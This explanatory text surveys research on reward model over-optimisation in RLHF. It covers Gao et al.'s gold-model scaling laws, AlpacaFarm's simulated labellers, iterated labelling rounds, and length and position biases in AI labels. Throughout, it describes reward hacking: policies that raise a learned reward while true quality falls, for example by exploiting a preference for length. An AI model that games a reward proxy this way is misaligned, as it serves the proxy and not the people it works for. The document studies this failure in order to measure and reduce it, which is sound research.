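Measuring how a learned reward fails takes far more labels than researchers can afford to buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels.

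The gold model is a language model, but its labels are oracle labels, which can't be wrong because the experiment defines the model's score as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

They optimised against each small reward model using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With both methods, the predicted reward kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

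Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, they found

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

gold score = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 (values invented for illustration), the scores are:

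| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the labelled data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model can learn to reward length without limit. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the predicted reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of predicted reward would still bring half a point of true reward, so the true reward would keep rising.

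Adding labels delays the problem, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of labels. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels is reached by about 10,000 labels.

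Aouad and colleagues also drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. They saw the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit, but haven't yet tested it with human preferences.

### Why AlpacaFarm added wrong labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built simulated labellers to develop training methods cheaply. They also trained several methods on both human and synthetic labels, a check missing from the crowd study of the simulated walker. The percentages show how often judges preferred each method's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. People judged the answers in the human-label column, and simulated labellers judged those in the other.

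| Method | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on the best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Training on every preferred answer | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Both columns rank the four methods in the same order. Two rankings of four methods would match by chance one time in 24, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. The often-quoted rank correlation of 0.98 also includes models that the team didn't train; people and simulated labellers only judged their answers.

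A single GPT-4 labeller agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but training with this single labeller did not reproduce the results obtained with human labels. The language model improved and then got worse as optimisation continued on human labels, but it did not decline with GPT-4's labels. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's labels, the opposite of the human result.

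Dubois and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's consistency. They measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. A reward model can closely imitate such a consistent labeller, which leaves few errors to exploit. To add variability, they created 13 labellers from three OpenAI models and various prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. This raised the rate to 0.43, and the decline appeared. Random flips alone also seemed to produce it, though less strongly.

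Over-optimisation can occur without label noise. Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels, evidently because their small reward models couldn't copy the gold model well enough. The GPT-4 test also used GPT-4 as the judge, so any bias it had would have raised the score, which could hide a decline that people would have noticed.

The noisy synthetic labels simulated human labels realistically but were poor training data. When people judged the finished models, PPO with these labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. Developers therefore need different synthetic labels for predicting the results of training on human labels than for training the best model without paying people.

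### Labelling again after each round

An obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new labels on the improved model's answers and refit the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds, using a gold model to label the answers. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, and they ran most settings with eight random seeds.

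Heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and nothing the team tried eliminated over-optimisation completely.

Fitting the reward model to labels from all rounds worked best, but it also used four times as many labels as fitting it to the latest round alone. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds and kept the total number of labels constant, the advantage mostly disappeared, so the amount of data probably mattered more than the mix of rounds.

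Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was the safest choice. A model that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once it had over-optimised, even with a better reward model.

These rounds make the reward model match the labeller's preferences more closely. If the labeller is a biased language model, the reward model also reproduces that bias more accurately.

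### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* measures a bias that AI and human labels share, a preference for longer summaries. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, which rose to 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human ones. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated how raters would have chosen between summaries of equal length, the preference for the AI-trained model over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%. Length therefore accounted for more than half of its lead over an even split. Human labels showed the same effect, so checking AI labels against them wouldn't reveal it.

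The order of the answers also affects which one a model prefers. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. On those pairs, the largest usually chose the summary shown first, and the smallest nearly always chose the second.

A model labeller's preference for its own style is hard to distinguish from good judgement. AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to an older model's 79.0% of the time, while people preferred them 69.8% of the time. For ChatGPT's answers, the figures were 61.4% and 52.9%. Nine of the 13 simulated labellers ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so these gaps of about nine points are consistent with a preference for their own style. But their choices may also reflect real strengths that people missed.

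As with majority votes among people, collecting more labels per pair doesn't remove an error that all the labellers share. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1 point, and each labeller's impression of the difference varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows how often the averaged impression favours the short answer, both when labellers have no shared bias and when every labeller gives the long answer an extra 1.5 points for its length.

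| Labels averaged | No length bias | Shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 43% |
| 25 | 95% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 5% |

Averaging n labels shrinks their random error in proportion to 1/√n but leaves their shared bias unchanged. If that bias favors the worse response by more than the real difference in quality, extra labels make the wrong answer more certain.

Repeated answers from one language model aren't independent, so averaging them may not remove the errors they share. Lee, Phatale and colleagues sampled several written explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences, which lowered agreement with human labels. Shared errors are one possible cause, but the sampling may also have produced worse explanations.

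Researchers can correct for a language model's bias when they know its cause. If the model favors the response in one position, they can show it each pair in both orders and average the two judgments. To correct for length, they can compare responses of similar length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. These methods don't remove biases that nobody has thought to look for.

### Combining human and AI labels

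Simply mixing human and model-generated labels has not been shown to help. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model on both, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

People and language models can also divide the labeling by subject. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early use of AI labels published in 2022, trained its reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues recommend trained human experts for high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law.

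People can also check the AI labeller instead of adding to its output. In one version of PrefCLM, an expert labels 15 pairs, and the method keeps only the scoring programs that agree well enough with the expert. This helped most on the four-legged robot and on opening a drawer, where the version without expert labels had struggled. In a separate study, ten people commented on a robot arm that fed them, and the language models rewrote the scoring programs in response. Participants were more satisfied with the result than with the original policy or with a method that used one language model.

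It is hard to find detailed public accounts of how the largest developers now divide labelling between people and models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a cheap but biased estimate of human choices, and describes new work that combines many of them with a small set of good human labels. Even a small set is enough to measure the bias if people and the model label the same pairs. With 500 shared pairs and 75% agreement, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about four percentage points. Sorting the disagreements by length, position or source would show whether the model's mistakes are random or lean in one direction.
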